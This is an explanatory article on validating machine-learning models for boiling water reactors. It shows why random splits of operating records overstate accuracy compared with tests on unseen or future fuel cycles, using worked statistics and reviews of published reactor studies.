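# Validating machine-learning models on future operating periods under distribution shift

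## What is an operating cycle, and what does it mean to test on a future one?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples. A computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. Engineers train models on an industrial plant's long operating records to predict how the plant will behave. They then test the model on records it did not train on, usually a random sample from the same history. But the plant will use the model in the future, when the equipment, fuel or operating conditions may differ from anything in those records. Validation on future operating periods means holding back the records from a whole stretch of operation, preferably the latest, and scoring the model on them.

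The boiling water reactor (BWR), a nuclear reactor in which water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly, is a good case to study because its history is already divided into operating cycles. Each cycle runs from one refuelling outage to the next. In other industries, the term can cover any stretch of operation between two changes in equipment, loading or conditions. US plants number their cycles consecutively from 01 under the Department of Energy's *GC-859 Nuclear Fuel Data Survey*, so researchers refer to "cycle 22", for example. Much of the published BWR evidence comes from one vendor, Blue Wave AI Labs of Indiana, and its partners. How the company chose each test set deserves close attention because it has put a machine-learning model into commercial use.

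### From one refuelling to the next

US reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to the EIA (2023), the federal energy statistics agency. At Columbia Generating Station, a BWR in Washington State, the cycle that ended in April 2025 lasted 662 days, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Two-month refueling cycle begins at Energy Northwest's nuclear power plant* (2025). Crews then replaced 256 of the core's 764 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the uranium. The American Public Power Association reports that the discharged fuel had been in use for six years. So an assembly serves for about three cycles, and two thirds of each new core is fuel that has already been through at least one.

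Ottinger (2014), in *Multi-cycle Boiling Water Reactor Fuel Cycle Optimization*, divides the design of that core into two stages. In the first, engineers look five or more cycles ahead to decide how many new assemblies they need and roughly how enriched the uranium should be (enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily). They also choose which used assemblies will go back in. In the second, they design the new assemblies, choose the position of every assembly in the core, and write an operating plan that sets the control rod positions, the dates for swapping one group of rods for another, and the flow of water through the core.

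Oktavian, Tunga and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predicting BWR Criticality with Data-Driven Machine Learning Model* that loading too little or too much fuel costs money. If there is too little, the reactor cannot hold full power until the planned end of the cycle, and its output declines early (operators call this coastdown). If there is too much, the owner has paid for fuel that goes unburned.

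The core begins to change once the reactor starts up. A reactor runs at steady power when k, the ratio of the size of each generation of neutrons to the one before, equals 1. A fresh core needs excess reactivity, the capacity to push k above 1, or it would run down within days. Pressurised water reactors offset this excess by dissolving boron in the coolant. This doesn't work in a BWR because the coolant boils, so designers mix gadolinium, a neutron absorber, into some of the fuel rods, and operators offset the rest with control rods.

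Gadolinium burns away faster than uranium, so an assembly's reactivity climbs to a peak and then declines, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its work on spent fuel. Operators use the control rods to compensate for the core's changing excess reactivity. According to an NRC training text, *General Electric Systems Technology Manual, Chapter 1.7, Reactor Physics* (2011), less than ten percent of the rods are usually in the core at the start of a cycle, and operators insert more as the gadolinium burns away, then gradually withdraw them until every rod is out shortly before the next outage. Records from two neighbouring days can be nearly identical, but the core's state in the second month of a cycle is quite different from its state in the twentieth.

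### What changes between cycles

Each cycle repeats this sequence with a different core. One difference is the fuel. Marshall, Ade and colleagues (2016), in *Axial Moderator Density Distributions, Control Blade Usage, and Axial Burnup Distributions*, used data from a 690-day cycle in which one reactor held four fuel designs at once. The density of the water, which slows neutrons so that they can cause more fissions, can vary by 80% or more along a single assembly. That profile shifts during a cycle and from one cycle to the next, as the fuel depletes and operators move the control rods. Marshall and colleagues called their recommendations preliminary because they had detailed data from only one cycle at one plant.

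Owners also change the plant. A power uprate is a licensed increase in a reactor's maximum output, and the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* lists approvals for increases as high as 20 percent. Columbia's owner plans to add 162 megawatts by 2031. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for Columbia plant uprate* reports that crews will do the work during refuelling outages, so the plant will differ a little after each one. Such changes are becoming common. POWER's *DOE Unveils Initiative to Add 5 GW of Nuclear Capacity* (2026) cites an industry survey in which more than 73% of US sites were interested in an uprate or planning one. About 48% were pursuing at least one supporting change, such as a longer fuel cycle. A model trained on the past decade of data from such a plant may soon be used in conditions that are absent from that data.

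The instruments also change from cycle to cycle. A large BWR typically has 172 fixed detectors in its core, on 43 vertical strings of four. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (Tunga, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how they age. Each detector is a small gas-filled chamber with a uranium coating. Neutrons split the uranium, the fragments ionise the gas, and the resulting current indicates the local neutron flux, or flow of neutrons. The coating depletes with use, and the detector loses sensitivity. Crews correct for this from time to time with a movable probe, but they can replace a detector only during a refuelling outage, so every cycle starts with its own mixture of new and worn detectors.

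### Planning without readings

Engineers use a core simulator, a physics program, to calculate power, steam content and water flow throughout the core. From these, the program calculates the margin to the thermal limits, which protect the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. One limit caps the heat a rod may produce per foot of length, because hot fuel pellets expand more than the cladding and can crack it. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual, Chapter 1.8, Thermal Limits* (2011) expresses how close the core is to this limit as a fraction, the highest heat rate in the core divided by the permitted rate, so a value of 1 means the core is at the limit.

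While the reactor runs, the monitoring program uses detector readings to correct the simulator. It compares the simulator's calculated readings with the measured ones, finds the coefficients that make them agree, and applies those coefficients to later calculations. The program runs automatically up to 24 times a day. Engineers call the corrected results online values and the uncorrected ones offline values. During planning they have only offline values, because the next core does not exist yet and no detector has taken readings in it.

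The two sets of values disagree, and the gap for a thermal limit is called thermal limit bias. *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence* (Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor, 2026) reports this bias for five cycles of one BWR. On the scale where 1 is the limit, the average gap in a cycle ranged from about 0.03 to 0.05, and the largest gap from 0.07 to 0.09. Because the bias drifts within a cycle and changes unpredictably between cycles, designers can't simply subtract it, so they leave spare margin. Too much margin wastes fuel, while too little can force operators to cut power or rearrange control rods at short notice.

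A model could help by learning the correction from past cycles, which have both kinds of value, and applying it to a cycle that has only the offline values. A test of the model should resemble this use.

### How to score a prediction

Developers divide their records into three parts. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to decide things like when to stop training or which version to keep. They use the test data for the final score, which is no longer a fair measure of performance on new data once they start using test scores to choose between versions.

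The usual scores compare each true value yᵢ with the model's prediction ŷᵢ over n test records:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of the true values in the test data

Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. RMSE takes the square root of the mean squared error, so an RMSE for a detector is in the same units as its reading. R² compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the test average. A perfect model scores 1 and the baseline scores 0.

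R² can be negative, despite the "squared" in its name. Suppose the true values over a test cycle are 10, 11 and 12, and the model predicts 13, 14 and 15, which matches the trend exactly but is always 3 too high. The squared errors sum to 27 and the squared distances from the average sum to 2, so R² = 1 − 27/2 = −12.5. If the true values are instead 0, 11 and 22 and the model is again 3 too high each time, the MSE is still 9 and the RMSE is still 3, but R² is 0.89. An R² from one cycle is therefore hard to compare with an R² from another in which the quantity varied more. R² also compares the model with a baseline that has an unfair advantage, because it always predicts the cycle's average, which nobody knows until the cycle is over. It is safer to read R² alongside an error in real units.

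### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) distinguish three forms of it in *Drift Happens*. Here, X denotes the model's inputs and Y denotes the outcome it predicts.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between X and Y stays the same. After an uprate, a model that takes thermal power as an input will receive higher values than any in its training records. The physics is the same, but the model was not fitted to data in that range.

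Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. If designers start planning cores with less spare margin, days close to a thermal limit become common, and a model trained on cores with more margin will have had few of them in its training data.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between X and Y, so that the same X goes with a different Y. For example, a worn detector gives a weaker raw signal than a new one in the same neutron flux. A new fuel design could also change the thermal limit bias at a given power and rod pattern, and a model whose inputs carry no information about fuel design could not adjust for this.

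Real changes tend to mix the three, as Holzinger and Colletti point out, and new fuel could easily bring all of them at once. The distinction is still useful for a reactor because engineers can spot unusual inputs before start-up, when the offline values for the coming cycle are already on file. They can detect a changed relation between offline and online values only after the detectors start producing measurements.

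### Three ways to hold data back

Suppose a plant has records from five complete cycles and wants a model for the sixth. The developer could divide the records in any of these ways:

| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | all three parts | all three parts | all three parts | all three parts | all three parts |
| Leave-one-cycle-out test (cycle 3's turn) | train | train | **test** | train | train |
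| Forward test | train | train | train | validate | **test** |

A random split assigns individual records by chance, regardless of date. Oktavian and colleagues used a random split in one of their two experiments, with 70% of records for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and said that it was not realistic. The training data includes records from every cycle in the test set, often from the day before a test record. This can cause temporal leakage, in which the model gets information about test records from training records close to them in time.

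The leave-one-cycle-out test holds out one whole cycle and trains on all the others. The developer can repeat it with a different cycle held out each time to collect several scores. This is much closer to the real task, but in the table the model tested on cycle 3 has been trained on cycles 4 and 5. If the plant first loaded a new fuel design in cycle 3, and assemblies stay for three cycles as at Columbia, then the same assemblies were still in the core during cycles 4 and 5. The training data would then include records of the new fuel that an engineer planning cycle 3 did not have.

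Only the forward test puts the developer in the same position as that engineer, because everything that shapes the model, including the choice between versions, comes from before the test period. Holzinger and Colletti use this method throughout. They train on all data up to a cutoff date, score the model on each later period, then move the cutoff forward and repeat. They warn that a model can score well on held-out data from the period it was trained on and still fail on later data.

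The BWR studies mostly tested on a cycle that was not later than all their training data. Oktavian and colleagues' second experiment tested on cycle 22 after training on cycles 20 and 23. The thermal limit study by Tunga and colleagues had eleven cycles and tested on each of the latest five in turn, training on all the others. The test data came after all the training data in only one of those five runs, which tested on a cycle still in progress at the time. The detector study by Tunga and colleagues also held out cycle 22 and trained on cycle 23. The researchers explained that they would ideally have tested on a complete future cycle, but the plant had collected data more often in recent years. Cycle 23 held more than 80% of the records, so holding it out would have left too little data for training.

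## Why does a random split make a model look more accurate than it will be?

A random split can inflate a model's score in two ways. One is temporal leakage, which would happen even at a plant where nothing changed. The other is the cycle effect, an offset that all the records of a cycle share and that the model's inputs do not explain. It may come from that cycle's mixture of worn and new detectors. With a random split, the model trains on part of every cycle, so it can learn each offset and apply it to the test records, but it cannot learn the offset of a cycle that hasn't started.

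A gap of a few weeks between training and test records can prevent temporal leakage, but it does not reduce the cycle effect.

### Copying the record next door

Take a quantity that a plant logs at regular intervals, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Its statistical behaviour never changes, so there is no distribution shift of any kind. Neighbouring records have a correlation of 0.99. Now take a "model" that knows no physics and simply copies the nearest record in the training data. Its expected squared error is

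E(y − y′)² = Var(y) + Var(y′) − 2 Cov(y, y′) = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

where y is the test record, y′ is the copied one and ρ is the correlation between them. If the copied record is adjacent, the error is 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02. The variance is 1, so R² is 0.98, which most engineers would be happy with. If the nearest training record is so distant that ρ is 0, the error is 2 and R² is −1. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 1.

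The decline between these two extremes depends on how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose it shrinks by 1% with each further step, so that records k steps apart have a correlation of 0.99ᵏ:

| Distance to the copied record | Correlation | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 69 steps | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 steps | 0.13 | 1.73 | −0.73 |
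| Very distant | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

With hourly records, copying becomes no better than predicting the average after about three days.

A random split almost guarantees that the training set contains a record close in time to each test record. Oktavian and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of records to training, so the chance that at least one of a test record's two immediate neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. For the nearest two records on each side, the chance is 99%. One cycle in their data had more than 7,000 records, or about ten a day for a cycle of normal length, so neighbours would typically be a few hours apart.

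Logging more often makes the problem worse. If the plant in the example doubled its logging rate, the correlation between neighbouring records would rise to about 0.995, the copying error would halve to 0.01 and R² would rise to 0.99, without anyone learning anything new about the plant. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a ship's records taken once a second, for which a random split measures little more than interpolation.

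Leaving the date out of a model's inputs does less than one might expect to prevent it from copying the outcomes of nearby records. A plant's inputs also change slowly, so two records an hour apart have similar inputs as well as similar outcomes, and a flexible model can use the inputs to match a test record to a training record from about the same time. Any input that only rises during a cycle, such as the total energy the fuel has produced so far, indicates when in the cycle a record was taken.

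Ecologists have studied this closely because they often work with observations from neighbouring places. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give the example of lizards that spread gradually along a chain of islands. Nearby islands have similar lizard populations because of this spread, and they also have similar climates. A model would therefore use climate to predict where the lizards live even if climate made no difference to them. The usual check for leftover correlation in the model's errors can miss this because the model has already used climate to fit the pattern.

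Roberts and colleagues also simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to each landscape. They could test each model on the other 99 landscapes, so they knew its true error, which a plant's engineers never do. Random cross-validation (splitting the data into several parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn) underestimated this error, as did scoring the model on its own training data. Holding out whole blocks of cells gave much more accurate estimates, provided the blocks were substantially wider than about ten cells, the distance over which the model's errors were correlated. Few earlier studies had compared blocked tests with a known true error. The experiment concerned space, but Roberts and colleagues note that correlation in time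 works in much the same way, along one dimension.

Terminology varies between fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They list eight types, and they reserve "temporal leakage" for tests on data older than some of the training data. Copying from neighbours falls under a different type, nonindependence between training and test samples, which they count as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. Their survey found 22 papers, across 17 fields, that had identified leakage, affecting 294 studies in all. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and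 648 affected studies. These totals cover every type of leakage, so they don't show how common the copying problem alone is.

### An offset shared by a whole cycle

The cycle effect needs a slightly richer model of the data:

y = f(x) + b + e

Here f(x) is the part of the outcome that the inputs explain. The offset b is the same for every record in a cycle and varies between cycles with variance τ². The noise e is drawn independently for each record and has variance σ². Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) start from the same equation with a linear f in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, where "clusters" correspond to cycles.

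In the best case for the developer, training has recovered f exactly, and each cycle has so many records that the noise averages out. Each cycle's offset is an independent draw around a common average, which the model has to estimate from K training cycles.

In a random split, a flexible model that can tell the cycles apart has already learned the offset of every cycle in the test set. Only the noise remains, so its expected squared error is about σ². In a new cycle the offset is unknown, and the best available guess is b̄, the average of the K past offsets. The error becomes

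E(b_new − b̄ + e)² = σ² + τ² + τ²/K = σ² + τ²(1 + 1/K)

The mean squared error on a new cycle includes τ² because that cycle has its own offset, and τ²/K because the average of K offsets is an imprecise estimate of the common average. With σ² = 0.25, τ² = 1 and K = 4, the mean squared error is 0.25 with a random split and 1.5 on a new cycle, so the RMSE rises from 0.5 to 1.22.

In practice, the model has to learn f from the same few cycles, and some of their offsets will end up in its estimate of f. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that this happens even with regression methods that don't estimate the offsets. The offsets may also not be independent. If they drifted steadily from one cycle to the next, for instance, the latest cycle would be a better guide than the average.

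A model can tell cycles apart without being given a cycle number. For each record, Oktavian and colleagues gave their model 90,000 numbers describing detector readings, power and the effects of two fission products throughout the core, as well as the control rod pattern. Since every cycle has its own arrangement of fuel, a model could easily identify the cycle from inputs this detailed.

Medical researchers face the same problem with patients. A phone or wearable sensor may produce hundreds of records per person, and a random split puts the same people in both the training and test data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the validation data should relate to the training data as future patients' data will. If the tool is for new patients, developers should keep all of a test patient's records out of the training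 data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a case from the microscopic study of tissue, where researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had tested on patients who were also in the training data.

It is tempting to think that a large number of records makes up for a small number of cycles. It doesn't. With m records in each training cycle, the two errors are

- random split: σ²(1 + 1/m)
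- new cycle: σ²(1 + 1/(Km)) + τ²(1 + 1/K)

In the example, increasing the records per cycle from 100 to 10,000 lowers the new-cycle error from 1.5006 to 1.5000. Increasing the number of cycles from four to ten lowers it to 1.35. Even an unlimited number of cycles leaves an error of σ² + τ² = 1.25, because the next cycle will still have its own offset. Reducing the error further requires an input that explains part of the offset, such as the age of each detector, which moves that part from b into f(x).

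### How the gap depends on the model

The size of the gap between the two scores also depends on how a model treats a cycle it has never met. Compare three models, all with perfect knowledge of f and the same four training cycles:

| Model | Offset used for a known cycle | Offset used for a new cycle | Error, random split | Error, new cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | average of all four | average of all four | 1.00 | 1.50 |
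| Recognising | that cycle's own | average of all four | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Matching | that cycle's own | that of one past cycle | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A random split overstates the pooling model's accuracy even though that model doesn't distinguish between cycles. The test record's own cycle contributed a quarter of the average, so the average is slightly closer to the right answer than it would be for a new cycle. The matching model does worst on a new cycle because it copies the offset of the most similar old cycle, which in this example is unrelated to the new cycle's offset.

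Statisticians have a formula for gaps like these. Rabinowicz and Rosset derived it for squared error and linear models, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any type of model, including deep neural networks, and to many other ways of scoring. For squared error, and with the inputs taken as given, it comes to

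true error − random-split error = 2 × (covariance of prediction and outcome in the random test − the same covariance in use)

For the copying machine, the covariance is 0.99 in the random test and 0 for a distant record, so the gap is 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, the difference between 2 and 0.02. For the pooling model, the covariance is τ²/K = 0.25 in the test and 0 in a new cycle, so the gap is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, as in the table. The same calculation gives 2 for the matching model. The formula doesn't work for the recognising model because it assumes that predictions vary as much in use as in the test, whereas this model falls back on an average for new cycles.

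Temporal leakage and the cycle effect therefore work in the same way. In both cases, the prediction contains information about the test record's outcome that it will not contain in use. Correlated data are therefore not a problem in themselves. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out records relate to the training records in the same way as future records will. They criticise Roberts and colleagues for recommending blocks too readily, though Roberts and colleagues accept that random folds can be fair when a model will only predict within the periods or groups it has already seen. That condition holds for an engineer filling gaps in the log of a past cycle, but not for someone planning the next cycle.

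Since the formula gives the size of the bias, a developer could keep the random split and correct the score. Rabinowicz and Rosset tried this on simulated data where the true error was 60.0, and the corrected scores averaged 60.1. They also note drawbacks to holding out whole clusters, such as that the number of clusters fixes the number of folds and that results are biased when clusters differ greatly in size. Both drawbacks would apply to a plant with records from four cycles of very unequal length. But the correction requires an estimate of how much the offsets vary, and four offsets provide a poor one. It also assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as past ones, which rules it out for, say, the first cycle after a power uprate. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave extrapolation to later times for further research.

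### Separating the two causes

A developer who finds a large gap between a random split and a whole-cycle test will want to know where it comes from. An intermediate split can help. It removes the test records' neighbours from the training data but keeps the rest of their cycle:

1. Divide each cycle into consecutive blocks, each covering several weeks.
2. Hold out one block as the test set.
3. Discard the records just before and just after it, far enough out that the remaining records are no longer correlated with the block.
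4. Train on everything else, including the rest of the same cycle, and repeat for the other blocks.

Statisticians call this hv-block cross-validation, and *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) credits it to Racine. The h is the number of records discarded on each side of the test set (*A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics*, 2024).

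To see how this separates the causes, add one more term to the earlier equation, a slow wandering within each cycle that the inputs do not explain. Let it have variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring records, and keep the other numbers as they were. A flexible model that recognises known cycles would then score roughly as follows:

| Split | What the model can exploit | Squared error |
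|---|---|---|
| Random | neighbouring records and the cycle's offset | a little above 0.25 |
| Blocks with gaps, same cycles | the cycle's offset only | 0.75 |
| Whole new cycle | neither | 2.00 |

Temporal leakage accounts for the difference of about 0.5 between the random-split and block scores, and the cycle effect accounts for the further 1.25 between the blocks and the new cycle. Better handling of neighbouring records therefore couldn't close most of the gap, so a developer with these scores should work on getting data from more cycles or adding inputs that explain the offsets.

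The gaps around the blocks need to be wide. If neighbouring hourly records have a correlation of 0.99, the correlation takes about 460 records, or 19 days, to fall to 0.01. In the landscape simulation, a buffer as wide as the range of correlation in the model's errors was enough. But Roberts and colleagues warn that this range can look shorter than it is, for the same reason as in the lizard example. Wide gaps also leave fewer records for training. In a real reactor, temporal leakage will be harder to separate from the cycle effect, because the offset can drift during a cycle, as the thermal limit bias does. A gap of several weeks would then also remove some information about the offset, and the comparison would count part of the cycle effect as temporal leakage.

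Rabinowicz and Rosset ran a simulation with much the same structure. One version had 400 records in eight clusters, each divided into five subclusters of ten, so the clusters resemble cycles and the subclusters resemble blocks. They first used a regression method that does not estimate the clusters' offsets. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated its error on new subclusters within known clusters, and by more when the clusters were also new. They then used a mixed model, which estimates each known cluster's offset and uses it to predict. For new subclusters within known clusters, the underestimate was larger than with the simpler method, because a random split exaggerates a model's accuracy more when the model makes more use of the correlation within clusters.

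Comparing successively stricter splits works on field data too. Roberts and colleagues used satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta to model which habitats the animals preferred. When they held out random positions, the model looked outstanding. When they held out whole animals, the scores were clearly lower and varied much more between folds. Also keeping apart elk whose home ranges overlapped did not lower the scores further, so the dependence lay within individual animals and not between neighbours. At a plant, a similar result would be a model that scored about the same on a block test as on the random split, but much lower on a whole unseen cycle.

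### How random validation rewards memorising

A random split can inflate some models' scores more than others, and so change which model ranks best. In the earlier table, where lower scores are better, the matching model is far ahead of the pooling model on a random split (0.25 versus 1.00), but the pooling model does better on a new cycle (1.50 versus 2.25). A developer who chose between them on random validation data would pick the worse one. Testing on a separate, untouched cycle would reveal its poor score, but only after the developer had chosen it.

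Random validation can also select the wrong settings within a single model. A kernel smoother predicts each value from a weighted average of nearby ones, and its bandwidth sets how wide that average is. On the series with a correlation of 0.99, random validation would select a very narrow bandwidth, because copying the adjacent record gives an error of 0.02, while averaging the whole series gives an error of 1. The wide average would be better for predicting a distant period. *Nonparametric Regression and Error Covariance Function Estimation* (2025) notes that bandwidth-selection methods that assume independent errors tend to break down when errors are correlated.

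The equivalent for neural networks is early stopping, where developers end training once the validation error stops improving, to keep the network from memorising its training data. If the validation records are near-copies of the training records, memorising lowers both errors, so early stopping doesn't prevent it. Oktavian and colleagues used a random split and took the closeness of their training and validation errors as a sign that the model generalised very well. Because the validation records came from the same days and cycles as the training records, that closeness is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new cycle.

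Several experiments have measured how often random validation leads to the wrong choice of model. In another simulation by Roberts and colleagues, the body mass of 50 imaginary species depended on latitude through a quadratic curve, with similar errors in related species. The task was to identify the right curve from eight of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation and two other methods that ignored relatedness identified the right curve in 12–18% of the 100 runs, and more often selected one that was too complex. A regression method that modelled relatedness directly identified the right curve in 60%.

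Rabinowicz and Rosset got a similar result with real sales records. They trained models on the Black Friday purchases of 100 random customers at one store to predict how much new customers would spend on an item, and repeated this 50 times. The model that did best on new customers used only the product category, but a model that also used details such as the customer's age, gender and marital status scored better in ordinary cross-validation. This is probably because, among only 100 people, these details partly identify a customer, which helps to predict that person's other purchases but not anyone else's. Yuval and Rosset found a more extreme case in simulated data from ten entities on five days, where ordinary cross-validation ranked three models in the reverse of their true order.

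The effect also appears in larger datasets. *TabReD* (2024) compared several kinds of model on three random splits and three splits by date, with training and test sets of the same size, and found that the rankings changed. XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors, had a smaller lead on the later data. *TabReD* suggests that tree methods may have benefited from time-based leakage in the random splits. Kapoor and Narayanan found a starker example in political science, where they re-examined studies in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Every such claim in their review failed because of leakage, and the complex models were no longer substantively better once they had corrected the errors.

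Changing the split does not fix a model that has learned to recognise its cycles. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, Little describes the link that complex models can pick up between a patient's identity and diagnosis as "an important problem that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix". Likewise, a whole-cycle test can expose a model that relies on the identity of past cycles, but the developer still has to change the inputs, the training data or the model itself.

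## What happened when reactor models were tested on cycles they had not seen?

The most direct comparison for a BWR comes from a short study of criticality that Oktavian and colleagues presented in November 2022 and posted online in 2024. They tested the same network design on a random split and on an unseen cycle of the same reactor. The study is partly a vendor's, since it came out of a summer internship at Blue Wave, but its main result is unfavorable to the vendor's methods.

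### The same network on two splits

About 10,000 records covered cycles 20 to 23. For each one, the network estimated k with every control rod withdrawn, which indicates how much excess reactivity the core has left. The core simulator had calculated this value daily from the recorded operating conditions, so the network was learning to reproduce another program's output rather than a measurement. Its inputs were the detector readings and other core-wide arrays mentioned earlier, the rod pattern, and five plant-wide values such as pressure and core flow. Convolutional layers, which scan an array for local patterns, processed the arrays, and two ordinary layers then combined everything.

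For the unseen-cycle test, Oktavian and colleagues trained on cycles 20 and 23, used cycle 21 to decide when to stop training, and tested on cycle 22. The RMSE column below is the square root of their MSE.

| Split | Data | MSE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | training | 2.611 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00051 | 0.977 |
| Random | validation | 2.668 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00052 | 0.977 |
| Random | **test** | 2.762 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00053 | 0.976 |
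| By cycle | training (20 and 23) | 5.117 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00072 | 0.944 |
| By cycle | validation (21) | 1.532 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00124 | 0.850 |
| By cycle | **test (22)** | 3.519 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00188 | 0.637 |

The test MSE was almost 13 times as large on cycle 22 as on the random split, and the RMSE was 3.6 times as large. A BWR starts a cycle with about 0.8% excess reactivity, or 0.008 in k, according to a source that Oktavian and colleagues cite. The RMSE was about 7% of that amount on the random split and 23% on cycle 22.

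The lower R² is not mainly due to a less variable test set. Dividing the MSE by 1 − R² gives the variance of the true values, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the random test set and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for cycle 22. If cycle 22 had varied as much as the random test set, its R² would still have been only about 0.69. A shortage of training records doesn't explain the drop either, because cycle 23 alone has more records than the roughly 7,000 that the random split left for training.

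The network's estimates for cycle 22 were too low at the beginning of the cycle and too high near the end. According to Oktavian and colleagues, the predictions tended to follow cycle 23's curve because that cycle supplied most of the training records. Subtracting a constant would not have removed the error, because the shape of the predicted curve was wrong. An overestimate near the end is awkward for a plant because it makes the fuel seem to last longer than it will.

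Planning a new core would be harder than this test in one respect, because the network received detector readings from cycle 22 itself, which a designer would not have. But this is one score from one cycle, and the network did noticeably better on cycle 21. The cycle 21 score was favored because that cycle was used to decide when to stop training, but some of the difference may be because cycles vary in difficulty.

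The choice of split can determine whether a model appears to improve much on current practice. Core designers now forecast a related quantity, the k of the core at operating temperature, by having a committee look at past cycles. Gruenwald, Nistor and Tusar (2022), in *Powering our nuclear fleet with artificial intelligence*, put the committee's typical error at about 0.002 and that of Blue Wave's commercial model at less than 0.0005. These happen to be close to the two test RMSEs in the table, though the comparison is only rough because the quantities and models differ and an average error is not an RMSE. A model with the random-split error would have about a quarter of the committee's error, while one with the unseen-cycle error would hardly improve on the committee. Gruenwald and colleagues, two of whom worked for Blue Wave and one for the reactor owner Constellation, do not describe the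 split behind the Blue Wave figure.

Some data sets do not allow such a comparison. In *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift*, Furlong, Alsafadi and colleagues (2024) modelled a distortion of the power distribution in pressurised water reactors, caused by deposits of corrosion products and boron on the fuel. They shuffled 2,352 records from two cycles at the Catawba plant, trained a network on 80% of them and later cross-validated it on random folds. They took consistent scores across the folds as a strong sign that the network would do well on unseen data. But the distortion occurred only in cycle 8. Holding out that cycle would have left no positive examples for training, and holding out cycle 7 could have revealed only false alarms. With one affected cycle, the data cannot show whether the network learned what causes the deposits or only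 features particular to cycle 8.

### Two detector models with different jobs

In their detector study, Tunga and colleagues also report a good score on mixed cycles and a worse one on cycle 22, but the scores come from different models.

SurrogateNet estimates a detector's reading from the simultaneous readings of other detectors. An engineer could use it when a detector fails or drifts. It relies on the near-symmetry of the core, in which 76 detectors on one side of a diagonal have partners with very similar readings on the other. The network takes all 76 readings from one side and estimates the 76 on the other. The 20 detectors on the diagonal have no partners, so Tunga and colleagues built separate versions for them that use all the other detectors in the core. During training, they set inputs to zero with a probability of 20% to prepare the network for failed detectors.

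LPRMNet is for planning, so its inputs are quantities engineers can project before a cycle begins, including the simulator's power distribution, the water flow and the rod pattern, adjusted for how depleted the rods are. Each of the 172 detectors has its own network.

For SurrogateNet, Tunga and colleagues divided the records of all four cycles into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. For LPRMNet they trained on cycles 20, 21 and 23 and tested on part of cycle 22. Both data sets excluded periods when the reactor was below 90% of full power. The RMSEs, in the units of the detector readings, were:

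| | SurrogateNet, all cycles mixed | LPRMNet, cycle 22 | Core simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over detectors | 0.50 | 1.35 | 3.68 |
| Worst detector | 0.88 | 2.28 | – |

The rise from 0.50 to 1.35 can't be attributed to the new cycle alone, because SurrogateNet had readings taken at the same moment as the one it was estimating, often including a near-copy from the symmetric partner, while LPRMNet had no readings at all. Tunga and colleagues warn against comparing the two results and explain that they chose each test to suit the model's intended use. Separating the effect of the new cycle from that of the missing readings would take at least one more run, such as SurrogateNet on cycle 22 or LPRMNet on the mixed split.

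The 1.35 is also not quite a score on an unseen cycle, because Tunga and colleagues used half of cycle 22 for validation and the other half for testing. They did not use cycle 22 to adjust the networks' internal numbers, but the validation half could influence which version they kept of each of 172 networks. An engineer planning a cycle has no records from it to guide that choice. If Tunga and colleagues divided the cycle at random, 75% of the test records would have had an immediate neighbour in the validation half. Using cycle 22 for validation favours the model, though it probably can't account for much of the difference between 1.35 and 3.68.

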